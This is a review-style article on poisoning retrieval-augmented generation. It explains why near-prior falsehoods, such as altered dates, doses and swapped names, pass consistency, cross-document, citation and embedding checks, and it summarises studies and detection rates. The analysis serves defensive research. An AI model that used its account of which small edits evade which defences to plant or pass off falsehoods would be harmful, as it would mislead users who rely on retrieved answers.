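# Plausible falsehoods that pass a language model's consistency checks

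## Retrieved documents, prior beliefs and small falsehoods

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model answers the question using those documents. Developers use RAG because a model's training stops at some date and because models sometimes state false things with confidence. A current, relevant document helps with both problems. Search engines with written summaries, customer-support assistants and government tax helplines all work this way.

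Anyone who controls a retrieved document has some control over the model's answer. Developers can screen retrieved text with consistency checks, which test whether it agrees with another source, such as the model's own knowledge or the other documents. These checks catch crude falsehoods more easily than those that differ only slightly from the model's prior beliefs, such as a dose off by a few milligrams, a year shifted by two, or one false sentence on an otherwise accurate page.

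### How a RAG system reaches an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects documents (encyclopedia pages, news articles, internal manuals) and a program splits each one into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar topics get similar vectors. These vectors make up the index.

When a user asks something, the system turns the question into a vector too and looks for the closest chunks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text *T* for a question *Q* as

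$$S(Q, T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

where *f_Q* and *f_T* are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retriever keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores. That number is small. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, used three passages per question, and the experiments in *RAGuard* (2026), which proposes a layered defence, used five.

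Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that production systems typically add a reranking stage. A reranker is a model that compares the question with each candidate chunk in finer detail, reorders the candidates and passes on only the best. Retrieval and reranking scores all measure relevance rather than truth. The language model then receives the question, the surviving chunks and an instruction to answer from them.

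### Where false text gets in

Corpus poisoning means planting or altering documents so that a system retrieves them and answers wrongly. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) explains that a planted document that resembles the user's question can rank among the top *k* results and push out legitimate evidence. If the system retrieves three passages, one planted passage is a third of the evidence.

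This threat model assumes an attacker who can only add or edit documents. *RAGuard* specifies write access to the document collection and no access to the model's weights, the users' questions or the prompt. According to Zou and colleagues, an attacker could realistically edit Wikipedia, publish fake news or run a malicious website that the system later collects, and an insider could add a file to a company's private collection.

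Studies differ over whether the attacker can change existing documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lets the attacker add one document per targeted question but not modify or delete existing ones. Nie and colleagues let the attacker both add and modify documents. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a preprint on government tax guidance, considers an insider with valid credentials who alters a figure in an official document.

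This difference matters a good deal for small falsehoods. An added document has to compete with others to be retrieved. Nie and colleagues found that many published poisoning methods become much less effective once a system chunks and reranks documents, because chunking breaks up the planted text and rerankers favour passages that answer the question on their own. Texts built to withstand chunking mostly survived it. An edited document largely avoids this competition because its text is almost the same as the honest version's, so it ranks about where that version ranked. It also replaces the true version, and in the case of Patil's insider it carries a valid signature.

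Fasolino studied falsehoods that enter later, between retrieval and the prompt, when a compromised cache or an altered document store supplies changed text to the model. The false passage doesn't have to be successfully retrieved, so it is easier to see what the model itself does with it.

Corpus poisoning here means adding false content to the corpus. It does not include hidden commands to the model, floods of irrelevant passages or secret trigger phrases, which are separate attacks with separate defences. *RAGuard* also leaves these out of scope.

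### What a model holds before it reads

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. The prior is the model's belief about a particular answer, including how confident it is, before it reads any retrieved text. "Belief" is shorthand for an answer the model gives fairly consistently when asked.

To measure a model's prior beliefs, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked it the 1,294 questions in their *ClashEval* benchmark without a document and recorded its answers. They measured its confidence in each answer as the average log probability it gave to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Models tend to agree with whatever view a yes/no question suggests, so Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used a stricter test. They counted a position as a belief only if the model took it under every rewording of the question and rejected the alternatives.

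A knowledge conflict can be a disagreement between retrieved text and the model's prior, or between retrieved texts. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) calls these context-memory conflict and inter-context conflict. It also includes a third type, intra-memory conflict, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes as a model giving different answers to different phrasings of the same question. In that case, the model has no single prior on the question that a falsehood could be close to.

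When a retrieved document conflicts with a model's prior belief, either may be wrong, and often it is the model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 46.7% of Wu and colleagues' questions correctly from memory and 94.1% when given the correct document. A system that always kept its prior answer would lose all of that improvement.

The operator's instructions also affect how much a model relies on its prior beliefs. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement than when the prompt demanded strict adherence. Fasolino found an extreme case with Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. When told to answer only from the supplied passages and given three that were true but off-topic, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs. In a system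 like that, prior beliefs have little influence on the answer, so they offer very little protection against a false passage.

### Falsehoods close to the prior

A near-prior falsehood is a false statement close enough to the model's prior beliefs to seem plausible. It takes three forms. The examples are invented.

- **A minimal factual edit** swaps one detail for a similar one. An entry on a composer places her studies in Leipzig, and the altered entry places them in Dresden.
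- **An altered number or date** keeps the sentence and changes the value. A museum's page gives 1874 as its opening year, and the altered page gives 1876.
- **A mostly true passage with one false claim** surrounds the error with accurate material. Six correct sentences explain how a dam works, and a seventh has it surviving a flood that in fact breached it.

The forms overlap, since the one false claim in a true passage may itself be an altered date.

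### Three meanings of "near"

The literature uses closeness in at least three senses and often slides between them.

The simplest measure is numerical distance. Wu and colleagues multiplied figures in their documents by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. Names and places have no such scale, so for these the researchers used three grades that depend on judgement (slight, significant and comical).

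Sun and colleagues define general plausibility as fit with common sense and basic logic, regardless of the numbers. In their example, a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder. A passage that attributes them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one that attributes them to a dance party is an implausible one. The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

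Two features of that experiment limit what can be concluded from the figures. The plausible passages came from existing datasets, but a language model wrote the implausible ones by altering passages, so the two sets may differ in more than plausibility. The datasets also contain questions with several acceptable answers, so the score measures how often GPT-5.2 kept its own belief, which is not quite the same as how often it resisted a falsehood.

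The third sense is agreement between the surrounding text and what the model knows. For example, a wrong date can appear among ten facts that match the model's knowledge, or among ten that are new to it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) found that models from 2023 had a strong confirmation bias when some of the evidence matched their memory, even when contrary evidence was also present. Accurate surrounding text may make a model more likely to accept a false claim, but it may also make it less likely to. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues in which models kept their original wrong answer more often if that answer appeared anywhere in the text.

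*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older results that show how much the surrounding text might matter. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. Xie et al. instead supplied fluent passages that contradicted the models' answers, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. A plausible reason is that the details around a swapped name still fit the original. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used models of different generations.

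A falsehood can easily be small in one of these senses and large in another. A page that says spiders have nine legs is off by only one but is absurd, while a village's population can be wrong by a factor of ten and still seem plausible.

Similarity between the vectors of two passages is a poor guide to any of the three. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the cosine similarity between the original and altered passages was 0.9998, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Across 174 altered pairs, larger changes in the figure did not produce larger changes in the vector.

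### Distance from the truth and distance from the belief

It also matters what a falsehood is close to. In one question, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o's prior was 20 mg. They then showed it documents with different figures.

| Dose in the document | Distance from the reference (30 mg) | Distance from the prior (20 mg) | GPT-4o's answer |
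|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 27 | 17 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 18 | 8 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 0 | 10 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 15 | 25 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 270 | 280 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted 45 mg and rejected 12 mg, although 12 mg was much closer to its prior. A single question can't establish a general pattern, but this one shows that the two distances can rank the same falsehoods in opposite orders.

Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they measure deviation from the model's prior or from the reference value. Their text describes the first, but the caption of the corresponding graph describes the second, and they created the altered values by multiplying the reference value. The two deviations are the same when the model's prior is correct, but GPT-4o's prior was correct for only 57.8% of the drug-dosage questions. For the rest, a false document can match the prior exactly. A page that gave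 20 mg for olanzapine would have matched GPT-4o's wrong answer, and the model would have been more likely to accept it as a result.

One remedy is to test a model only on questions it answers correctly without retrieved documents. Yigit-Sert (2026) did this in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* and kept 74 of 100 questions for GPT-4o. The model's prior belief then matches the truth, so a planted figure of 97 billion neurons in the human brain, instead of the true estimate of about 86 billion, is equally far from both.

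### How studies score the damage

Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the planted answer, but papers use different rules to score it. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains the planted answer and not the correct one, so a reply that reports both is a failure. A rule that checked only for the planted answer would count the same reply as a success. Patil's main test doesn't use the model's answer. It counts an altered document as a success if no defence blocks it, so the rate without a defence is 100% by definition.

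A low attack success rate is also easy to get. Wu and colleagues observe that a model can excel at rejecting wrong documents by ignoring all documents. Clean accuracy, the accuracy when nobody has planted anything, reveals this, because a system that ignores its documents loses the benefit of retrieval. The same concern applies to the context preference rate, which is the share of answers that follow the retrieved text rather than the prior, since whether a high rate is good depends on whether the text is true.

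Measuring the effect of false passages also requires a baseline run without them. Yigit-Sert found that GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer on 56.8% of questions after reading three false passages, and on 37.8% after reading three supposedly correct ones. The second figure may be that high because automatic retrieval had brought in noisy or incomplete text. The planted falsehoods account for the difference of 19 points, or 14 questions out of 74.

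Refusal rate is the share of questions that the system declines to answer. A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. But refusal can also be the attacker's goal. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) studied "blocker" documents, which stop a system from answering, and found that existing safety metrics for language models miss this weakness. Clean accuracy also misses it, because clean accuracy is measured with no planted documents.

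Fasolino found that corrupted passages often made a model lose a correct answer without making it repeat the planted value. With one corrupted passage, the model lost 35.7% of the answers that it had otherwise got right, while the planted value appeared in 10.8% of its replies. With three, the losses rose to 72.0% and refusals to 62.9%, but the planted value still appeared in only 15.2% of replies. The test covered one small model and 37 distinct questions, so the exact rates won't transfer. Of the replies that contained the planted value, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically quoting the false figure and then calling the context insufficient. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model spotted the falsehood, and a user may still take the false figure from the reply.

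## What consistency checks compare, and why small errors pass

There are three main kinds of consistency check. Prior-agreement checks compare retrieved text with the model's own belief, cross-document checks compare retrieved documents with one another, and citation checks compare a sentence of the answer with the passage it cites. The belief, the other documents and the cited passage are used in place of the truth, but each may be wrong or may not cover the fact in question.

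### Comparing documents with the model's belief

A program can't look up a language model's belief directly, so these checks usually begin by having the model write it down. The method in *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) has three stages and starts from a question and the retrieved passages, ten per question in the main experiments.

1. The model sees only the question and writes a passage from memory. It can write nothing if it has no reliable information.
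2. The program labels each passage as memory or as retrieved text. The model sorts them all into groups that agree internally, identifies conflicts between the groups and filters out irrelevant passages. It can repeat this stage.
3. The model proposes one answer for each group, compares the answers and returns the one it judges most reliable.

That judgement depends on where the information came from, how many sources confirm it, how often it appears and how thorough it is, but it follows no fixed formula. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) adds the model's own confidence to these factors.

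In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's memory passage named Zachary Levi. One retrieved document supported that answer, but four named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and so corrected its mistake. The same procedure would presumably let four false documents override a correct memory.

The method also needs a passage written from the model's memory to compare the documents with. When Wang and colleagues allowed at most one such passage per question, the model wrote 0.69 on average. It therefore wrote none on roughly three questions in ten, so the method could not check those documents for agreement with the model's prior beliefs.

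*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter before a similar comparison. The filter sorts the retrieved documents' vectors into two clusters and looks for one that is suspiciously tight, since texts planted for the same question tend to resemble each other. It also measures word overlap to avoid discarding a cluster of mostly genuine documents. When only one of five documents is planted, the filter catches almost nothing, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) between 2.4 and 9.7. Zhou and colleagues accepted this to avoid losing genuine documents, and left the lone planted document to the next stage, conflict resolution.

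Conflict resolution takes three steps. First, the model receives the question alone and writes relevant information from its training in under 50 words, or reports that it has none. Next, it receives that text with the surviving documents and merges whatever is consistent. It is instructed to exclude documents that give a specific answer without context, that are written to direct the system, or that are irrelevant or conflicting. Finally, it receives the merged text and its original text, with a warning that the external information may be untrustworthy, and writes an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, conflict resolution mattered most.

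Of those instructions, only the rule about conflicting documents could exclude the museum page from the previous section with 1876 in place of 1874. The page is relevant, contains no commands, and gives the date in its original context. The rule could exclude it only if another document gave the right year or the model had recalled that year in its 50 words. This is an inference from the procedure, since Zhou and colleagues tested documents that an attacker inserts whole and did not test small edits to genuine documents.

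### What SeCon-RAG extracts

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, compare a structured extract of each document. A language model reads the document and lists its entities, its main point (the "intent") and the relations between the entities. Another prompt then has a model judge the document in three ways:

- whether its intent and entities fit the question
- whether its relations and context fit the other retrieved documents
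- whether it is factually compatible with the model's own knowledge, "considering key entities"

The output is a verdict on the document's information: poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy. The system answers from the trustworthy information only.

Si and colleagues' extraction prompt treats data as well as names as entities. In their example, a passage about the French aeroplane *L'Oiseau Blanc*, the entity list includes the year 1927, and one of the relations gives that year as the date the aeroplane disappeared. Changing the year in the passage would therefore change both the list and the relation. If "entity" meant only a named person, place or thing, changing a number would leave the entities the same, and the model-consistency test would find no inconsistency.

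In the same example, the passage gives the take-off date as 8 May 1927, but the extract keeps only the year, so changing 8 May to 18 May would not change the extract. The model can detect an altered figure only if the extract includes it and the model knows the correct one. This is again an inference, because Si and colleagues tested inserted false documents and prompt injection but not small edits.

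SeCon-RAG has an earlier filter that compares the network of entities and relations in each document with those in ten hand-picked clean documents. Si and colleagues argue that clean documents produce densely connected networks, while the networks from planted documents are sparse or broken. That seems plausible for a text written to push a single answer, but an edited page keeps the original page's network with one label changed. Tone also affects the scoring. In an example from the appendix, a gushing false sentence about Frank Sinatra scored 8 out of 10 for being misleading, partly because of its persuasive wording. A wrong date in flat encyclopedia prose wouldn't have such wording to raise its score.

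Newer defences still include this kind of check. *TRIS* (2026) combines a language-model consistency check with two other filters, one that compares documents across several embedding spaces and one that looks for text written in two parts, a trigger for the retriever and a payload for the language model. The argument is that a planted document must satisfy several requirements at once and is likely to fail at least one. This holds better for added documents than for edited ones, because an edited page needs no trigger to be retrieved. The consistency check may then be the only filter that could catch it, but a near-prior falsehood is by definition plausible to the model. *RAGuard* instead measures how the model's answer and its uncertainty change when each document is removed.

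### How the model's own error sets the tolerance

A simple numerical check shows why a prior-agreement check can't just be made stricter. Suppose the model believes that a quantity is *b*, and the check accepts a document's figure *x* if it is within a factor *r* of that belief:

$$\frac{b}{r} \le x \le b\,r$$

In the olanzapine question, the reference maximum dose was 30 mg and GPT-4o's belief was 20 mg. The true figure is 1.5 times the belief, so *r* must be at least 1.5 for the check to accept a correct document. At *r* = 1.5, the check accepts any dose from 13.3 to 30 mg. Pages that give 15, 18 or 25 mg all pass, although 15 mg is half the true maximum.

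If the model's prior estimate had been 29 mg, a factor of about 1.03 would have been enough to include the correct dose of 30 mg, and the check would have accepted only doses from 28 to 30 mg. If the estimate had been exactly 30 mg, the check could have required an exact match, but the document would then have added no new information. A prior-agreement check can be strict only where the model's estimate is already accurate, which is where retrieval is least needed.

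The designer also can't set *r* separately for each question, because that would require knowing the answer. One option is a single tolerance wide enough to accept, say, 95% of correct documents. It would have to cover all but the worst 5% of the model's errors, and it would apply to every question, including the ones the model knows well. The designer could instead widen the tolerance when the model is less confident. This would help with easy questions but give the least protection on hard ones, and the check would still reject the truth when the model is confidently wrong.

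A rule requiring exact agreement with the model's prior answer would reject the correct document whenever that answer was wrong. GPT-4o's prior answer was wrong on 42.2% of Wu and colleagues' drug-dosage questions.

Real models don't apply a symmetrical range. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg for olanzapine but rejected 12 mg. By this rule, a range around 20 mg that extends up to 45 mg would start at 8.9 mg and so include 12 mg. The calculation describes the trade-off in building such a check, but it doesn't predict which figures a given model will accept.

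Wang and colleagues' data show how often the trade-off arises with ordinary search results that contain no planted text. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. For 19.2% of the questions, the model's answers with and without the search results conflicted, and one of the two was correct. Always trusting the model's memory would have given the right answer in 47.4% of those conflicts, and always trusting the retrieved text would have done so in 52.6%.

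The benefit of retrieval varied across the four sets of questions:

| Question set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet from memory | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 50.4% | 58.0% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.8% | 36.0% |

Retrieval lowered accuracy where the model answered best from memory and raised it on the obscure facts and the biomedical questions. Natural Questions was an exception, because the model answered poorly from memory there and retrieval still made it slightly worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to noisy search results. More recent models can answer more from memory, but organisations often use RAG for internal manuals, new regulations and recent events that aren't in any model's training data. *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes that defences of this kind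 are less applicable where the model lacks reliable knowledge of the domain.

### Comparing documents with one another

Cross-document checks avoid this dependence on the model's memory. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes one for web search. The language model first answers the question separately from each retrieved document. A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral. If the probability of contradiction is above 0.5, the system records a conflict between the two documents. It then looks for a large set of documents with no conflicts among them and answers from that set.

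If four pages give 1874 as the year the museum opened and one gives 1876, the system drops the odd page. If only one page gives the opening year, no other answer contradicts it, and a wrong year survives. An insider who edits the only official page creates this second situation. The size of the error then makes little difference, because the check has no second value to compare the year with.

Some checks compare smaller units. *ArbGraph* (2026) splits documents into single claims and links those that support or contradict each other. It then adjusts each claim's credibility according to its links and suppresses the weak claims before the model writes an answer. This should help when a passage is true except for one false sentence, because the sentences no longer have to be accepted or rejected together. The method still needs another claim about the same fact to compare with the false one.

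Contradictions can also be hard to find even when all the necessary documents are present. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) studies language models as validators of retrieved text. It distinguishes documents that contradict themselves, pairs that contradict each other, and sets of three in which one makes the other two incompatible. Suppose one page says a ferry sails on Mondays and another says the island's harbour closes on Mondays. They conflict only if a third page says the ferry uses that harbour. A program that examines documents two at a time would miss this conflict.

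Agreement between documents is also ambiguous evidence. ReliabilityRAG treats it as a sign of reliability, but TrustRAG's clustering filter treats very close resemblance as a sign that one attacker wrote several texts. Both can be right, since independent sources agree on facts while copies also share wording. An edited document is likely to pass both checks because it agrees with the honest documents on nearly everything and there is only one copy of it.

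#### Why vectors hide the difference

Many cross-document filters compare vectors rather than statements. Patil offers a mathematical explanation of why this fails for numbers. Many embedding models produce a passage's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. If the passage *d* has *n* tokens and an edit changes *t* of them to produce *d′*, then

$$\|\eta(d') - \eta(d)\| \le \frac{t}{n}\,B$$

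where *η* is the embedding model and *B* is the largest change in any one token's vector. Changing two tokens in a 200-token passage moves the average by at most 1% of *B*. The size of the numerical change doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof assumes that unchanged tokens keep the same vectors. In the transformer models that produce most embeddings, each token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so an edit can shift all of them. Patil's measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 produced an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9997 to the original. When Patil set the detection threshold at a shift of 0.05, neither of two embedding models flagged any of the 174 altered pairs. At 0.02, one model flagged one pair and the other flagged three.

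Patil also argues that two published defences would miss the $15,500 edit. RobustRAG generates an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers by vote. In a large collection, the altered passage may be the only retrieved passage that states the deduction, so no majority would outvote it. TrustRAG's filter would put the original and altered passages in the same cluster, and its language model would then have to detect that two otherwise identical texts contain different numbers. Both arguments are plausible, but Patil bases them on how the systems work and doesn't test either system on that edit.

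#### A test of combined checks

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, did test a combined system on small edits. Their program looks for suspicious wording and formatting, compares the two halves of each document, compares documents with one another and looks for outlying vectors. It also uses an NLI model to test whether the documents support the generated answer. It combines the results in a trust score:

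$$T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 - P)$$

*F* measures support for the answer, *C* measures agreement between documents, and *P* is the estimated probability of poisoning. The program classifies an answer as untrustworthy if *T* is below 0.5, and it lowers the score further when *P* is above 0.70.

The researchers took documents from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and altered some of them in four ways, with about 15 altered samples for each. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, wrote the answers.

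| Alteration | Share detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction to the model | 100% | 79.6–100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53.3% | 30.1–75.2% |
| Added false qualifiers or hedges | 20.0% | 7.0–45.2% |
| Swapped names or numbers in place | 0% | 0–20.4% |

The system missed every in-place swap. For these documents *P* averaged about 0.32, so the last term added 0.17 to the trust score. To pass, the answer then needed only 0.33 of a possible 0.75 from the other two terms. With so few samples, the true detection rate could be as high as one in five. The scoring also counted a swap as missed even if the retriever never fetched the altered document, so some of the missed swaps never reached the program.

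The test put cross-document comparison at a particular disadvantage. Each document contained only one question and its best answer, in 20 to 30 words, so the other retrieved documents probably contained little about the swapped detail. A collection where several pages repeat the same fact would provide more text to compare.

Giri and colleagues also found that their NLI model gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated texts. When they tested whether documents supported the answer, they therefore couldn't count a high contradiction score against a document, because that would have penalised every harmless off-topic page. The same problem could affect systems that mark two documents as conflicting whenever the score passes a threshold, although other NLI models may distinguish the two cases better.

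### Comparing an answer with its citation

*VeriCite* (2025) checks citations after the model has written its answer. It splits the answer into statements and gives each one to an NLI model as the hypothesis, with the cited passages as the premise. The system keeps the statement if the passages entail it, and discards it as unsupported if they contradict it or are neutral.

This catches invented and misattributed claims, but not falsehoods in the source. If the museum page gives the wrong year, 1876, and the answer repeats it with a citation to that page, the passage entails the statement and the check passes it. If the model instead gives the correct year from memory and cites the same page, the passage contradicts the statement and the check removes it, as designed.

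*Verified Misguidance* (2026) observes that citation-checking frameworks check only how an answer relates to its source, not whether the source is appropriate for the question. Giri and colleagues make a related criticism of RAGAS and ARES, two tools for evaluating RAG systems. Both measure whether the answer is faithful to the retrieved text, so an answer that is faithful to a poisoned document scores well.

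Entailment models can also miss a changed value in the comparison they are meant to make. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced values in retrieved passages, so that an answer with the original value had to come from the answering model's memory, then tested whether an entailment model could tell these answers from those that used the passages. On 408 cited claims from Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, the AUROC was 0.532, with a 95% interval of 0.415 to 0.646. AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.

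The average entailment score was higher for the claims from memory (0.329) than for the claims from the passages (0.214), when it should have been lower. *Cited but Unused* attributes this to models that answer from memory and then pick a passage that agrees with what they have written. The passage then matches the claim in everything except the one value that matters. Three other entailment models did no better, so a weak choice of checker doesn't seem to be the cause.

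Searching the cited passage for the claimed value would have been much simpler than computing an entailment score, and would have worked better. The value appeared in the passage for 96.5% of the cited claims from context and none of the 35 from memory, so a search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. It would raise false alarms when an answer converts units or rounds a figure, and it couldn't show that a value in the passage was true. But it compares the detail that changed, whereas the entailment score seems to reflect how similar the two texts are overall.

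Human annotators also miss these mismatches. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-examined RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators had marked unsupported statements in model answers. The revised version added 3,540 marked passages, and 900 of them (25.4%) were numerical or logical inconsistencies. In one example, according to the source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew). The answer contained "100 passengers and 5 crew", which the original annotators had not marked. If developers train or score a checker on labels with such omissions, it may learn to accept small numerical mismatches.

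### A limit on any test

All of these checks turn text into a signal (a score, a verdict, a position in a cluster) and reject the text when the signal looks wrong. How well they can work depends on how much the signal differs between honest and false text.

Statisticians measure that difference with the total variation distance. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The outcomes that a test rejects are one such set. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of false texts that it rejects, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest texts that it rejects. The gap between these rates therefore can't exceed the distance:

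$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le d_{TV}(\text{honest}, \text{false})$$

Suppose a check gives each text a suspicion score. Scores for honest text follow a normal distribution, and scores for false text follow the same distribution shifted upwards by *δ* standard deviations. The distance between the two distributions is then 2Φ(*δ*/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A crude falsehood might shift the score by 3 standard deviations and a near-prior one by 0.5. These figures are illustrative and weren't measured on any real check.

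| Shift in the score | Total variation distance | Best detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.20 | about 13% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.87 | about 91% |

The one-sided test in the last column rejects every text that scores above a cut-off. No other test on this score detects more false texts at the same false-alarm rate. For the small shift, lowering the cut-off until the test catches about 60% of the false texts would also make it reject about 40% of the honest ones.

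False alarms matter more when planted text is rare. Suppose the system checks 10,000 passages and one in 100 is false. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test rejects 495 of the 9,900 true passages. With the small shift, it also catches about 13 of the 100 false ones, so only about one in 39 rejected passages is false. With the large shift, it catches about 91, so roughly one in six rejected passages is false.

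Existing defences already discard a noticeable amount of honest text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that TrustRAG wrongly flagged many benign texts. That paper proposes a competing defence, but Zhou and colleagues' own figures also show that TrustRAG's clustering filter discarded between 12% and 33% of clean documents when nothing had been planted, depending on the dataset and the embedding model. Another document may contain the same fact as a discarded one, but the loss is more serious when the discarded page was the only one with the right figure.

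The limit applies only to the features that a check measures. Zhou and colleagues compared the perplexity (how unexpected a text's wording is to a language model) of clean and planted documents. Shafran and colleagues had reported a marked difference between the two, but Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap. A filter that uses only perplexity therefore can't separate them well, whatever cut-off its designer chooses. More elaborate processing of the perplexity scores can't reduce the overlap either.

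A vector barely distinguishes a $15,000 deduction from a $15,500 one, but adding a feature can separate them. Patil's program extracts the amount and what it refers to, then checks whether the amount matches the same item in a registry compiled from other documents. This doesn't separate false pages from honest ones perfectly, because an honest page with this year's new deduction will also disagree with last year's records. The check would also give wrong results if the registry were wrong or if an attacker had altered it as well as the page.

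## How acceptance changes with the size of the error

*ClashEval* provides the most direct evidence. For this benchmark, Wu and colleagues altered the same fact by different amounts and recorded whether models repeated the altered version. On average, models repeated it less often as the error grew, but there were many exceptions. Most of the benchmark's errors are also larger than a typical near-prior falsehood.

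### How ClashEval grades errors

The researchers collected web pages and had GPT-4o write questions about them, along with the correct answers and the excerpts that contained those answers. They then made several false versions of each excerpt.

| Domain | Source | Questions | Alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | UpToDate, a medical reference site | 249 | Figure multiplied by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10 |
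| News | Associated Press stories from March 2024 | 238 | Same multipliers |
| Sports records | Wikipedia pages on Olympic records | 191 | Same multipliers |
| Years | Wikipedia | 200 | Moved by up to 100 years, in steps of 20 |
| Names | Wikipedia | 200 | Slight, significant or comical change |
| Places | Wikipedia | 200 | Slight, significant or comical change |

These counts add up to 1,278, although the paper gives a total of 1,294 and doesn't explain the difference.

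A slight change turns the name Bob Green into another ordinary name, Rob Greene. A significant change turns it into Bilgorn Grevalle, which is invented but sounds like a name, and a comical change turns it into Blob Lawnface. For Miami, the three versions are Fort Lauderdale, Marisole and Miameme.

Each model answered every question first from memory and then with one excerpt provided. The second answer could match the first, the excerpt or neither.

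The benchmark has few very small errors. The smallest change to a figure is 20%, which only two of the ten multipliers, 0.8 and 1.2, produce. The smallest change to a year is 20 years according to the description of the method, or 11 according to a worked example that doesn't fit that description. Both are much larger than a two-year error, such as changing a museum's opening from 1874 to 1876. Any conclusion about errors that small has to extrapolate from the measured trend.

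### How often models followed a false document

The rates below are for cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. All six models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Followed the false document | Kept its correct answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
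| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |

GPT-4o followed false documents nearly twice as often as Claude Opus, even though it was then the highest-ranked model on a public leaderboard. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 90.1% of the time and GPT-4o 90.3%, so ignoring documents in general doesn't explain why Claude Opus followed fewer false ones.

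These rates average over errors of all sizes, including many crude ones. If acceptance falls as errors grow, the rate for the smallest errors should be above 60.8% for GPT-4o and above 31.3% for Claude Opus. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains far more false documents than a real system would receive, so the rates aren't estimates of how often deployed systems go wrong.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed a false document less often when the researchers added four more documents, chosen for their similarity to the question. GPT-4o's rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3% (the single-document rate here differs slightly from the one in the table), and Claude Opus's fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. But Claude Opus also became worse at accepting corrections. When its own answer was wrong and the document was right, it followed the document 90.1% of the time when given that document alone and 77.8%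 of the time when given all five.

### The downward trend and how to read it

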